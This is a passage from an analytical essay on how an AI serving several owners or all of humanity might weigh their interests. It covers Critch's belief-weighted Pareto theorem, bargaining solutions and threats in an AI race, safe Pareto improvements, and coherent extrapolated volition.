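The formula follows from splitting expected utility by history. Because the machine can choose at random between policies, every Pareto optimal policy maximises w<sub>1</sub> times owner 1's expected utility plus w<sub>2</sub> times owner 2's, with each expectation using that owner's beliefs. Owner 1's expected utility is the sum, over possible histories h, of P<sub>1</sub>(h) times the utility owner 1 expects if h happens. What the machine does after h changes only the term for h, so owner 1's expected utility changes by P<sub>1</sub>(h) times the change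 in what owner 1 expects after h.

Bayes's rule updates the probabilities of competing hypotheses by the same multiplication, and Critch's proof uses this resemblance. In the proof, a hidden coin toss decides both whose beliefs about the world are true and whose utility the machine should serve. The starting weights are the odds of the toss. The coin is a fiction, and neither owner has to believe that predicting well makes anyone's wishes more important. If the owners share the same beliefs, P<sub>1</sub>(h) and P<sub>2</sub>(h) are equal and cancel out, which leaves Harsanyi's fixed weights.

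### A bet over a cake

In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will find a cake and either split it equally between them or give it all to one of them. Each values half a cake at 20, a whole one at 30 and none at 0. Alice thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the robot's sensor will show the cake as red and a 10 per cent chance that it will show it as green, while Bob thinks green has the 90 per cent chance. Neither cares about the colour itself.

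| Policy | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|
| Always halve the cake | 20 | 20 |
| All to Alice if red, all to Bob if green | 27 | 27 |
| Always give it all to Alice | 30 | 0 |

The second policy is a bet on the sensor. Alice thinks she has a 90 per cent chance of a whole cake, so she values the bet at 0.9 × 30 = 27. Bob reasons the same way about green, so both prefer the bet to an even split.

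Suppose the weights start at 1:1 and the sensor shows red. Alice gave red a probability of 0.9 and Bob gave it 0.1, so the weights become 9:1. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 9 × 30 = 270, halving it scores 9 × 20 + 1 × 20 = 200, and giving it all to Bob scores 30, so Alice gets the cake. If the sensor had shown green, the weights would have become 1:9 and Bob would have got it.

No fixed weights can produce this policy. If each owner's weight is less than twice the other's, the robot halves the cake whatever its colour. If one owner's weight is more than twice the other's, that owner gets the whole cake every time. At exactly 2:1 the robot could do either, but the owner with less weight would never get more than half. Every fixed-weight policy therefore leaves at least one owner with less than the 27 they expect from the bet.

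The bet is worthwhile only if Alice and Bob disagree enough. If Alice gave red a probability of p and Bob gave green the same probability, the bet would be worth 30p to each, which is more than 20 only when p is above two-thirds. When p is two-thirds, one observation moves the weights to 2:1, the ratio at which the robot no longer has to choose halves.

### What happens to equality

As Critch points out, a policy that maximises one owner's utility and ignores the other's is also Pareto optimal. Its starting weights are 1 and 0, and no observation can raise the zero. The theorem holds for any starting weights, including 1:1 and 60:40, so Pareto optimality doesn't rule out any distribution of weight. B would refuse a weight of zero because B would do better by racing, an alternative that Pareto optimality doesn't take into account.

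Owners who start with equal weights may not keep them. Suppose a machine takes 1,000 sensor readings and 60 per cent are red. One owner expected each reading to be red with probability 60 per cent, and the other expected 50 per cent. The weights shift to about 7.5:1 in the first owner's favour after 100 readings and more than 500 million to 1 after 1,000. The second owner would lose much less weight by the end if they learned from the readings. If they began by treating every possible frequency of red as equally likely and updated with each reading, the ratio would be about 8:1 after 100 readings and 26:1 after 1,000.

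Blume and Easley had found something similar in markets. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006) shows that in any Pareto optimal allocation, whether a consumer survives in the long run depends only on patience and beliefs. Other things being equal, the survivors are those who learn by Bayes's rule and whose initial set of possibilities included the truth.

The owner with the most data and analysts is likely to be the best at predicting what the AI will observe. A developer would usually know more than a government, let alone the public, about what its own AI would encounter. So even if the owners started with equal weights, the AI would come to favour the developer over time. The others could insist on fixed weights, but they would then be turning down a bet they expected to win.

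The loser of a bet may also refuse to honour it. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, restated the theorem with an example in which the cake itself is either red or green, and noted that such contracts help only if the owners will still uphold them after the bets are settled. Once Bob sees a red cake, the contract gives him nothing, so he has a reason to seize the robot if he can. The theorem rules this out by assuming that the owners choose a policy at the start and then leave the machine alone. Critch and Russell did not cover owners who keep some control, which they left for later work. Owners might also misreport their beliefs to a machine that had to learn them, a problem Critch raised but did not solve.

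### Agreement for opposite reasons

Alice and Bob both want the bet, but they can't both be right about the sensor. Whichever colour it shows, one of them gets the whole cake and the other gets nothing. If their utilities are on a common scale, the bet yields a total of 30, while halving the cake yields 40. Their expected utilities from the bet add up to 54, although no outcome provides that much.

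The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity". In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), he imagined a poor country that could have a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. Some of its people want the bridge because they think it will end the old way of life, which they dislike. The rest treasure the old way of life and want the bridge because they think it will bring a little convenience and change nothing important. Mongin held that this unanimity gives an international organisation no reason to pay for the bridge, because the two groups' reasons contradict each other.

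Such cases are easy to construct. Mongin showed that, on standard assumptions, whenever two people's probabilities differ and they rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways, there is a bet that both prefer to its mirror image. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives an example from the design of institutions, in which both sides of a dispute support a two-thirds voting rule because each believes that more than two-thirds of voters are on its side.

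Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler propose that a group should be bound by unanimous preferences only when everyone agrees on the probabilities involved. In their example, two gentlemen are considering a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5, so he will fight if he thinks his chance of winning is above five in six. Both want to fight because each puts his chance at 85 per cent or more. Under the proposed rule, the group's beliefs must be a weighted average of its members' beliefs, and its utility must be a separately weighted sum of their utilities. With equal weights in both, Alice and Bob's robot would give each colour a 50 per cent chance and halve the cake.

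Some restriction like this is needed for a group to have beliefs of its own. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) summarises and extends earlier theorems showing that, if members' beliefs conflict, a group can't both follow every unanimous preference and maximise expected utility with one set of beliefs, unless it becomes a kind of dictatorship. Critch's machine avoids this because it doesn't use a single set of beliefs. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) explores another approach, for people who hold a range of probabilities instead of one. One of its conditions requires every combination of the members' beliefs to be represented among the group's.

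How much the objection matters depends on what the owners' agreement is meant to show. Mongin was writing about a policy-maker or moral observer who needs a reason to prefer one option to another. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler say they object only to society using the gentlemen's agreement to justify the duel, not to the duel taking place. Alice and Bob can likewise still sign their agreement. Critch's theorem still holds as an account of which policies self-interested owners would accept, and a robot that refused the bet would look worse to both of them. But anyone who defends the resulting weights as fair because both owners agreed to them needs to answer Mongin's objection.

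Counting only agreements that rest on shared probabilities has a problem too. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Both then tell an observer that the total number of white balls drawn is probably odd. Each must have drawn a white ball and assumed that the other drew a black one, so the observer should conclude that the total is two, which is even. A group that adopted its members' shared belief would be wrong. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) similarly objects that the rule proposed by Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler can require a group to follow a preference that all its members would abandon if they pooled what they knew.

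Alice and Bob should therefore discuss their beliefs before they bargain. Critch's theorem assumes that neither any longer wants to change their beliefs in response to the other's. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people who start from the same beliefs can't knowingly go on disagreeing. Yet disagreements persist, and *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) cites the huge volume of trade in financial markets as evidence.

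Their paper also offers a milder test for telling a bet from other deals. A deal passes if everyone prefers it and there is some belief they could all share under which they would all still prefer it. A deal between a founder who gives her start-up a 90 per cent chance of success and an investor who gives it 30 per cent can pass, because she wants to shed risk and he is willing to bear it. The cake bet fails because Alice would prefer it only if the chance of red were above two-thirds, and Bob only if it were below one-third.

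An agreement to share an AI can pass this test even when the owners disagree. Suppose A puts its own chance of winning the race at 82 per cent and B puts its own at 30 per cent, which can't both be right. With the same risk of disaster as before, A expects about 57 units from racing and B expects 21. A 65–35 split of the 90 units from a shared AI gives them 58.5 and 31.5, so both sign. Both would also sign if they agreed that A had an 80 per cent chance of winning, because they both gain from avoiding disaster. Adding a clause that shifts part of the split from one owner to the other depending on what the machine observes would fail the test, because under any shared belief one owner's expected gain from the clause is the other's expected loss.

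## How bargaining power and threats set the weights

A shared AI would give A and B an expected 90 units to divide, and both prefer it to the race whenever A gets between 56 and 76 units. Harsanyi's and Critch's theorems don't determine which split within that range to choose. Bargaining theorists try to determine it from what each party can get without the other, how long each can wait, and how much each can hurt the other.

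### Nash's solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, imagined two highly rational people who know each other's preferences and bargain equally well. He set each person's utility for no agreement at zero, so that the numbers measure gains over the disagreement point. He then looked for a rule that picks one agreement from any set of possible agreements and meets four conditions:

1. No other possible agreement is better for both people.
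2. The units in which we measure each person's utility make no difference.
3. If the possible gains are symmetrical, so that swapping the two people's gains always gives another possible agreement, both people gain the same amount.
4. If the two people would pick some agreement from a large set, they still pick it when some of the agreements they passed over are no longer available.

The only rule that meets all four conditions is to choose the agreement that maximises the product of the two people's gains. To see why, suppose we measure gains in units that make both equal 1 at that agreement. No agreement can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, the two people could hold a lottery with a small chance of that agreement and otherwise the 1, 1 agreement, and the product of their expected gains would be more than 1. So all the possible agreements lie within a larger, symmetrical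 set in which gains add up to at most 2. Under the first and third conditions, the two people choose 1, 1 from the larger set, and under the fourth, they still choose it from the original set.

Nash gave the example of Bill and Jack, who can barter but have no money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, which are worth 8 in total to Bill and 9 to Jack. In return, Jack gives Bill a pen, a toy and a knife, which are worth 4 in total to Jack and 20 to Bill. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, and the product of their gains, 60, is higher than for any other swap.

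The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, so an AI that gave their utilities equal weight would leave it with Bill. Nash's rule gives it to Jack, because this lowers Bill's gain by a seventh, from 14 to 12, and raises Jack's by a quarter, from 4 to 5. An AI would arrange the same swap if it gave Bill a weight of 1 and Jack a weight of 2.4, which is Bill's gain of 12 divided by Jack's gain of 5. In general, the weights that reproduce Nash's solution are inversely proportional to the gains. Jack's larger weight doesn't mean that he matters more, because the units of their utilities are arbitrary.

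In the race example, A's fallback is 56 and B's is 14, which leaves 20 of the 90 units as the gain from agreeing. The product of the two gains is largest when each is 10, so A gets 66 and B gets 24. B loses one unit for every unit A gains, so the weights for this solution are equal, and the inequality is entirely in the agreed division. The third condition treats A and B alike only after subtracting their fallbacks. If both had expected nothing from the race, the same rule would have given them 45 each.

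A more dangerous race doesn't necessarily help B. If disaster is worth −100 to each party instead of 0, racing becomes worse for both by the same amount, and Nash's solution still gives A about 73 per cent of the control. A higher chance of disaster narrows the gap modestly, because A expects more from the race and so loses more. If the race carried a 45 per cent risk, A would expect only 44 units from it and would accept an equal split, yet Nash's solution would still give A about 61 of the 90 units.

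B also does worse under Nash's rule if it is more willing to accept a smaller gain to avoid the risk of getting none. Suppose B's utility is the square root of its gain over the fallback, so that the first few units matter most to it. The product is then largest when B gains 6.7 units and A gains 13.3.

### Other rules for dividing the gain

Economists have questioned the fourth condition most. Suppose a law prevents A from receiving more than 70 units. Nash's solution still gives A 66 and B 24, because the law rules out only deals that they would not have chosen anyway. But the law cuts A's largest possible gain from 20 to 14, which one might expect to weaken A's claim.

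Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced the condition with the requirement that a person shouldn't end up with less when new possibilities let them get more at every level of the other's gain. The resulting solution gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could have had. With no cap, A and B could each have gained at most 20, so each gains 10 and the split is again 66 and 24. With the cap, the gains must be in the ratio 14 to 20, so A gets about 64 and B about 26.

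The egalitarian solution gives both parties the same gain, which here too results in 66 for A and 24 for B. Unlike Nash's and Kalai and Smorodinsky's solutions, it needs a common scale for the parties' utilities. Because it equalises gains, not totals, A keeps its 42-unit head start.

The rules' results differ more when the parties can't trade utility one for one. Tomasik gives such a case, with the deep ecologists and animal welfarists who are racing to control an AI. When victory was worth 100 to each side and defeat 0, even odds led to a compromise worth about 60 to each. Now suppose the ecologists have an 80 per cent chance of winning. Tomasik assumes that if the welfarists get a utility of W, the most the ecologists can get is 100 − W²/100. The ecologists therefore lose little utility from the welfarists' first gains and more from later ones.

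| | Ecologists | Welfarists |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 80 | 20 |
| Nash | 88.9 | 33.3 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 88.8 | 33.5 |
| Egalitarian | 90.6 | 30.6 |
| Equal weights | 75 | 50 |

Tomasik's own table, which goes up in steps, gives Nash's solution as about 88 for the ecologists and 34 for the welfarists. The last row shows what an AI would choose if it gave both sides equal weight on their 0 to 100 scales. The ecologists would refuse that outcome, because 75 is less than they expect from the race. An AI that maximised a weighted sum would have to give the ecologists one and a half times the welfarists' weight to reach Nash's solution.

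### Compromise weighted by power

Tomasik concludes from cases like this that compromises "are necessarily weighted by power". People can value every organism equally in their own utility functions, but those with more power still get more of what they want from the deal. He finds this regrettable and sees no way around it.

Weighting by power differs from dividing everything in proportion to the odds of winning. The ecologists are four times as likely to win the race, but they end up with less than three times the welfarists' utility. The division also depends on what each side can do for the other. Tomasik imagines one AI that wants paperclips and is twice as likely to win as another that wants staples. If they want nothing in common, the natural compromise gives two-thirds of the resources to paperclips. But if someone invents a staple with room for a paperclip inside, the staple AI can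 offer to include paperclips in return for more than a third of the resources, even though its chance of winning hasn't changed.

Power-weighting can protect good causes as well as bad ones. Tomasik describes a farmer who wants slavery restored. A compromise with the farmer would be at least 99 per cent against slavery, because slavery's opponents have so much more power. The same rule would have produced a very different compromise in a society where slaveholders held the power.

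With three or more parties, some of them can leave and make a deal of their own. The Shapley value is a common way to allow for this when the parties can transfer utility freely. Each party gets the average of what it adds when it joins, taken over every possible order of joining. A adds 56 if it joins before B and 76 if it joins after, which averages 66. B adds 34 if it joins after A and 14 if it joins before, which averages 24. C can neither win nor disrupt anything, so it adds nothing in any order and gets nothing. Without free transfers, there are at least three competing extensions of these ideas, as Tomasik notes, and they can disagree.

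Bargaining weights also depend on how each side expects its power to change. Tomasik thinks the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering could grow considerably, so he wouldn't settle early for too little. He compares the choice to a start-up's decision about whether to sell. Holding out can backfire, as it did for Groupon, which turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was valued at less than that by the stock market by 2012.

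### Patience and the option to leave

Nash assumed that the two sides bargain equally well and didn't describe how they bargain. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed a specific procedure. One party proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or makes a counter-offer in the next round. They alternate offers until one of them accepts. Each party discounts later payoffs, so a unit received in the next round is worth δ<sub>A</sub> to A now and δ<sub>B</sub> to B, where both are less than 1.

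Suppose A and B bargain this way over the 20 units they would gain by agreeing, and keep receiving the equivalent of their fallbacks while they talk. Let x be the fraction of the gain that A gets when A proposes, and y the fraction that B gets when B proposes. A needs to offer B only what waiting a round would be worth to B, so 1 − x = δ<sub>B</sub>y. In the same way, 1 − y = δ<sub>A</sub>x. Solving the two equations gives

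x = (1 − δ<sub>B</sub>)/(1 − δ<sub>A</sub>δ<sub>B</sub>)

If both discount factors are 0.9 and A proposes first, A gets about 53 per cent of the gain. The extra 3 percentage points come from going first, and they shrink towards zero as the rounds get shorter. If B is less patient, with a factor of 0.8, A gets about 71 per cent of the gain, which brings A's total to 70.3 units and B's to 19.7. A government facing an election or a company running out of money could be in B's position, because it needs a deal soon even if its fallback is as good as ever.

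The result is very different if the race starts only when someone walks out. Suppose A and B both stop building while they talk, and so get nothing until they agree. Equally patient parties with short rounds would then split the whole 90 evenly. But A would get 56 by leaving, so B has to raise its offer from 45 to 56. B has no reason to go higher, because A then gains nothing by leaving. The split is 56 and 34, and the entire gain from the agreement goes to B. If leaving had been worth only 40 to A, it wouldn't have affected the deal, because A would have stayed for the 45.

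| | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep building during the talks | 66 | 24 |
| Both stop, but either can walk out and race | 56 | 34 |
| Both stop, and neither can race | 45 | 45 |

A pause during negotiations can therefore shift the terms in the weaker party's favour, even if the pause ends when the talks do, so the leader may refuse to pause until it has a deal.

### How people bargain in experiments

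Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested these two ways of treating a fallback in *An outside option experiment*. The conventional method uses the outside option as the disagreement point in Nash's formula, which would give A 66. The strategic analysis predicts that an outside option makes no difference unless the bargainer would otherwise leave to take it. In their experiment, the strategic prediction did well compared with the conventional one.

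Even when fallbacks are the disagreement point, they matter less than theory predicts. In an experiment published in 2013, Anbarci and Feltovich had subjects bargain over a cake with a series of different opponents. Each pair's disagreement payoffs were random, unequal, and known to both bargainers. Some pairs played a Nash demand game, in which both name a share at the same time and get their disagreement payoffs if the demands add up to more than the cake. Others bargained with less structure.

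Theory predicts that one extra unit of fallback will raise a bargainer's share by half a unit, since the two bargainers split whatever is left evenly. Subjects responded only about half that much, both to their own fallback and to their opponent's. The pattern appeared in both games and in early and late rounds, so inexperience doesn't seem to explain it.

In a later experiment, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) made subjects earn their fallbacks. About a quarter of the time, one bargainer's fallback was worth more than half the cake, so an equal split would have left that person worse off than no deal. Subjects still responded too little to their bargaining position, which suggests that the earlier subjects didn't ignore their fallbacks just because they hadn't earned them.

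Nash's formula doesn't account for people's tendency toward equal division, and researchers disagree about what causes it. Some think that people care about fairness or about other people's payoffs. Others think that strategic models fit the evidence well enough if one describes the game correctly.

A and B are like the unequal pairs in the later experiment, because A's fallback of 56 is more than half of the total of 90. Nash's solution gives A 21 units more than an equal split would. Half of that increase would leave A with 55.5, just below the 56 it expects from racing. If A and B bargained like the subjects in the 2013 experiment, B might get nearly all of the gain from the deal, but still much less than half of the total. Fairness can influence how the parties divide the gain, but A will walk away from a deal that leaves it below its fallback, unless it cares enough about fairness to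 accept a loss.

It is also uncertain how far these laboratory results apply to governments. An official who concedes units for the sake of fairness is giving up something that belongs to other people, and may have to explain the concession to them. The norm in these experiments also concerned two people who both had to agree, so the subjects had no reason to set aside a share for anyone outside the negotiation.

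### Threats

In his 1950 paper, Nash assumed that neither party could affect the other's well-being without the other's consent, but rivals with powerful technology can. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) extended the theory to cases where threats play a role. Each party first commits to what it will do if they fail to agree. Those commitments determine the disagreement point, from which the parties bargain as before.

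Suppose A can sabotage B's project if the talks fail. This would cut B's fallback from 14 to 4 and A's own from 56 to 54. The fallbacks now add up to 58, which leaves 32 to gain. Each party gets its fallback plus half of that gain, so A ends up with 70 and B with 20. A has gained 4 units by threatening to make both of them worse off.

If the parties can transfer utility one for one, A's payoff is half of the total plus half of the difference between A's fallback and B's. A party therefore gains from a threat whenever carrying it out would hurt the other party more than itself. This can help the weaker party too. Suppose B can commit to a cyberattack that would reduce A's utility by 15 and B's by 5, and A keeps its own threat. The fallbacks become 39 and −1, so A gets 65 and B gets 25, slightly more than B would get if neither made a threat. B's share grows because it can do damage, even though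 its chance of building a powerful AI hasn't changed.

In the theory, A and B always reach a deal, so nobody carries out a threat and the total remains 90. But A has to convince B that it would give up 2 units to hurt B after the talks had failed, when it would no longer gain anything by doing so. Nash assumes that A can commit to this. In practice, B may think that A is bluffing, and A may then carry out the threat to protect its reputation. A would end up with 54 units and B with 4, which is 32 fewer in total than under the deal.

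In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that such losses could be enormous in a future where groups with different values bargain over most of the world's resources. They imagine one person who cares a great deal about animals and another who doesn't care about them at all and threatens to mistreat large numbers of them. Unlike an ordinary trade, this threat will probably leave the first person thinking the world would have been better if the other had never existed, whether or not the first person gives in.

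Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that on many moral views, bad outcomes count for more than good ones or take fewer resources to produce. On those views, groups that spent only a small fraction of all resources on carrying out threats could destroy most of the future's value. Even if nobody carried out a threat, people with good values might be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to people with fewer scruples. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't looked into the subject in depth, and that people are reluctant to publish on it because learning about threats can make threats more likely.

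### A minority that wants hell

The choice of disagreement point can give a very small group enormous power. Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing this in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, which Yudkowsky had cited in connection with coherent extrapolated volition. In this model, delegates for different views bargain over what to do, and each can spend much of its limited influence on the decisions it cares about most. Arbital explains that this could let a few people who care strongly about animals outweigh many people with a weak opposing preference.

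If the delegates fail to agree, a lottery makes one of them dictator. Now suppose that 1 per cent of people genuinely want to create a hell for everyone but themselves. Let the other 99 per cent value heaven at 1, nothing at 0 and hell at −100, and assume that they would all create the same heaven. Under the lottery, each of them expects

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

This is negative, so the minority can offer not to create hell if it gets to use every resource as it likes, and the majority will do better by accepting. In general, if a fraction p of people want hell, the majority's expected value is negative whenever hell is more than (1 − p)/p times as bad as heaven is good. This threshold is 99 if 1 per cent of people want hell, and 999 if one person in a thousand does.

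The calculation shows that the majority would accept losing everything, but how much it loses depends on how the two sides bargain. Suppose the minority values controlling all the resources as much as it values hell, and values any share of them in proportion. If the minority can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it gets everything. If the two sides bargain as blocs under Nash's formula, the minority gets 51 per cent. If each person bargains separately, with equal weight in the formula, the minority gets 2 per cent. A minority of the same size that wanted the resources but not hell would get 1 per cent under either version of the formula.

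An equal chance of becoming dictator can favour whoever would do the most harm with the position, even though it looks like a fair starting point. Yudkowsky agreed in 2023 that Cederborg's case was more than enough reason not to start negotiations from a randomly chosen dictator. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, wasn't reliably smart enough to implement coherent extrapolated volition.

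### Refusing threats

One response to threats is never to reward them. If A knows that B will sign only a deal that gives it 24, A can choose between that deal, which is worth 66 to A, and sabotage, which is worth 54. A will take the deal, so it has no reason to threaten B. But this works only if A believes B will refuse anything less. If A doesn't, and carries out the sabotage, B gets 4 instead of the 20 it could have had by giving in.

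B also needs a way to tell a threat from an ordinary fallback, since A's racing hurts B too. One test is whether A would do the same thing if it couldn't influence B's decisions. A would still race, because it expects 56 from racing, but it wouldn't give up 2 units to sabotage B. A policy of refusing threats would therefore restore the split of 66 and 24, but it wouldn't make that split more equal.

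Refusal doesn't help against Cederborg's minority. Yudkowsky specifies that its members want hell for its own sake, not as a negotiating tactic. They would create it if they won the lottery, whatever the majority had said beforehand.

### Changing the disagreement point

A designer could instead exclude threats from the baseline against which an AI measures gains. The philosopher David Gauthier defends a related rule, under which nobody may bring to the bargain what they gained by exploiting the others. In Cederborg's case, the designer might replace the lottery with a baseline in which nobody builds the AI. The minority couldn't create hell in that world, so it couldn't win concessions by agreeing not to.

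But if everyone has to gain compared with a world without the AI, everyone has a veto. Suppose one person believes that an AI that leaves heretics unpunished is worse than no AI, and a heretic believes the same of an AI that punishes heretics. Perhaps neither would hold such a view after learning and thinking more, but one such pair among billions of people would be enough to rule out every AI.

A neutral starting point also has to be one that powerful parties will accept. If A and B measured their gains against a world with no AI, both would start at zero and end up with 45, but A would rather race. Someone could impose that starting point on A, or A might accept it out of fairness, but bargaining alone wouldn't lead A to accept it.

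Even a ban on sabotage would be hard to agree on. As long as A and B always reach a deal, a ban takes 4 units from A and gives them to B, so A will vote against it. Both parties can gain from a ban only if talks involving threats sometimes fail. Suppose talks without threats fail 10 per cent of the time, so that A expects 65 units from them. A would still prefer to threaten B unless the threat raised the chance of failure to more than about 31 per cent. Moorhouse and MacAskill likewise doubt that a legal system which reliably prevented destructive threats would be both stable and acceptable to everyone.

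### Safe Pareto improvements

The parties might also leave their threats in place but agree to limit the damage if bargaining fails. They don't need to predict who would have won the confrontation, as long as the agreement leaves everyone better off however the confrontation would have gone. Researchers call such an agreement a safe Pareto improvement.

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) use the game of Chicken as an example, in which two players each dare or swerve. Each does best by daring while the other swerves, but if both dare, they crash. If each expects the other to swerve, neither will accept a compromise. In their version, the second player can also concede, which gives the first player a payoff of 8 and the second 0. The second player would never do this voluntarily, because swerving is always better.

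The players agree in advance to write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper and reveal their choices together. What they have written determines what they must do in the real game and what one must pay the other:

| | Original game | With the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Both dare** | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| **First dares, second swerves** | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| **First swerves, second dares** | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
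| **Both swerve** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first gives them 3 in compensation, leaving the first with 5 and the second with 3. If both write "dare", they draw lots, with a 5/12 chance that they actually crash and a 7/12 chance that both swerve. Neither player does worse in any row than in the original game.

Each payoff v in the original game has become 0.5v + 2.5. This changes only the zero and unit of each player's utility scale, so every choice is as attractive relative to the alternatives as it was before, and the players should choose as they would have in the original game. If they had agreed only to make crashes milder, daring would have become more attractive, and they might have crashed more often.

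This also limits how often the method works. Without the option to concede, every outcome except a crash has the highest possible total, 6, so payments between the players can't improve those outcomes for one without hurting the other. Those payoffs must stay fixed, and any rule of the form mv + b that leaves them fixed leaves the crash payoff fixed too. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that in almost any game that isn't purely a fight over a fixed total, the players can avoid this limit by selling an outside party a contract whose value depends on what the players write.

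The argument assumes that players never choose an option that is always worse than another, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. It also assumes that they can make binding commitments together. Other papers study different ways of making these commitments. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) has each player hand its decision to a computer program. When the programs' default choices would clash, they can switch to an outcome better for both players. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) considers commitments that others can verify afterwards.

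Rivals over AI could use an agreement like this to replace real sabotage with something less wasteful, such as a payment or a limited loss of computing power. Even a party that expected to win the confrontation would have a reason to sign, which isn't true of a ban on threats. But the agreement works by preserving the original game's incentives, so a party that could have extorted concessions before can still do so.

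## Equal weight as the obvious point of agreement

Under bargaining theory, A gets a larger share than B, and C gets nothing. Some people still think self-interested parties would do best to agree on equal weight for every living person. They argue that haggling over unequal shares is slow and dangerous, and that equality is the rule everyone would expect everyone else to accept. They usually argue this to defend Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV).

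### What CEV would do

To run CEV, a superintelligence would predict what people would want if they had all its knowledge, time to consider every argument, and better self-understanding and self-control. It would act on whatever most of them would then agree about.

Arbital illustrates the first step with a friend who asks you for orange juice from the fridge. There is only lemonade, so you bring that because you think your friend would ask for it if they could see inside. In the other steps, someone who wants revenge on a rival family might drop the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to societies. Someone who wants to ban green shoes for the public good might change their mind on discovering how much of their motive was bitterness towards people who wear them.

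Even people who had been through all this wouldn't agree about everything. Nearly all of them might want the AI to stop a rogue machine from turning them into paperclips, while still disagreeing about pizza toppings. The AI should then stop the machine without interfering in their choice of toppings.

Yudkowsky thinks CEV is far too difficult a goal for the first advanced AI. He thinks that system should do a limited job that removes the immediate danger, and that people could agree in advance to pursue CEV afterwards. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* similarly argues that developers can leave the larger decision to humanity, which can take as long as it needs before committing to anything once there is no immediate risk of someone destroying the world with AGI.

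Agreement is easier to reach in advance, because nobody yet knows what the AI will conclude. Arbital gives the example of two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would accept an AI programmed with the other's figure, or with one halfway between. But both might accept an AI that works out the answer from the evidence, since each expects to be proved right. Similarly, Alice and Bob might each expect to like what humanity would want after enough thought.

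If Alice instead asks for an AI that follows only her own considered wishes, she has to persuade Carol, Dennis and Evelyn that her wishes are closer to theirs than Bob's are. Arbital suggests that at that point they might as well include everyone, and calls this the obvious Schelling point, or focal point. The agreement would have to hold until someone builds the AI, so Arbital adds that people would need to set up commitments or checks and balances now.

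### Why include every living person

Arbital gives three main reasons for including everyone who is alive. The first is moral, stated informally: don't be a jerk. A programmer who has the AI give everyone a volcano lair because volcano lairs are neat may not be selfish, but is still being a jerk to everyone who doesn't want one. Consulting only the programmer's friends would be unfair to everybody else.

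The second, strategic reason is to avoid what Arbital calls a slap-fight over world domination, since people who find they have been left out may withdraw their support or fight for control. The third is that "everyone now alive" is a simple boundary that includes everyone involved in current politics, and people can settle on it without first agreeing on a theory of who matters.

These reasons do not cover the same people:

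| | Could they help or resist? | Would others object on their behalf? | Does Arbital include them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who build or fund the AI | Yes | Not needed | Yes |
| Other adults who know about it | Some can, mostly in large groups | Sometimes | Yes |
| Young children | No | Yes, their families | Yes |
| Uncontacted tribes | No | A few campaigners might | Yes |
| The dead | No | Rarely | No |

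Arbital groups children and uncontacted tribes with people whose bodies are frozen in the hope of revival. It gives four reasons for including them: ignoring powerless living people seems much worse than ignoring powerless dead ones, these people will be present in the future the AI shapes, their relatives might take offence, and including them keeps the boundary simple.

The point about relatives is strategic, and it works well for children, because billions of parents would object to an AI that ignored their children's wishes. But it gives very little reason to include an uncontacted tribe, since its members' relatives are mostly in the same tribe and have never heard of AI either.

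A simple boundary gives the tribe somewhat more protection, because a rule that included everyone except isolated peoples would look arbitrary. It gives children less protection than it seems to, because "all living adults" is also a simple rule, and countries already use something close to it in elections. So only the moral reason clearly covers everyone Arbital wants to include.

Strategic reasons matter more in Arbital's explanation of whom to leave out. Arbital gives two other arguments against including animals directly. If people ought to include animals, people's considered wishes will lead the AI to do so anyway, and animals' own wishes might turn out to be horrifying. But Arbital acknowledges that both arguments would also justify an AI that followed only its builders' wishes. The builders could say that their considered wishes would include the rest of humanity if that was right,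 and that the rest of humanity might want something horrifying. People differ from animals here because they can sponsor the project, allow it to proceed, or get angry about being left out.

Arbital excludes the dead for much the same reason. It grants that some of them contributed to the project and that their values are probably closer to ours than those of any other excluded group. But the dead physicist Leo Szilard can't complain about being excluded, and the living can choose to take his wishes into account. An uncontacted tribe won't complain either, but Arbital includes it for moral reasons while excluding Szilard for strategic ones.

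### The argument on LessWrong

In 2025 this mixture of reasons led to an argument in the comments on the LessWrong post *Moral Alignment*. One commenter objected that CEV makes humans the only direct source of values, which "doesn't seem quite just" to other beings. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that people who say this are confusing morality with game theory.

In Habryka's view, each person would ideally like an AI that followed only their own values, including any concern they have for others. People include each other's values because they need each other's cooperation to get the AI built. Humans are a natural coalition because they will ultimately decide what future AI systems care about. Nobody needs to coordinate with animals, so animals will get their share through the humans who care about them. Habryka allowed that the coalition might also include powerful AI systems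 that humans are cooperating with.

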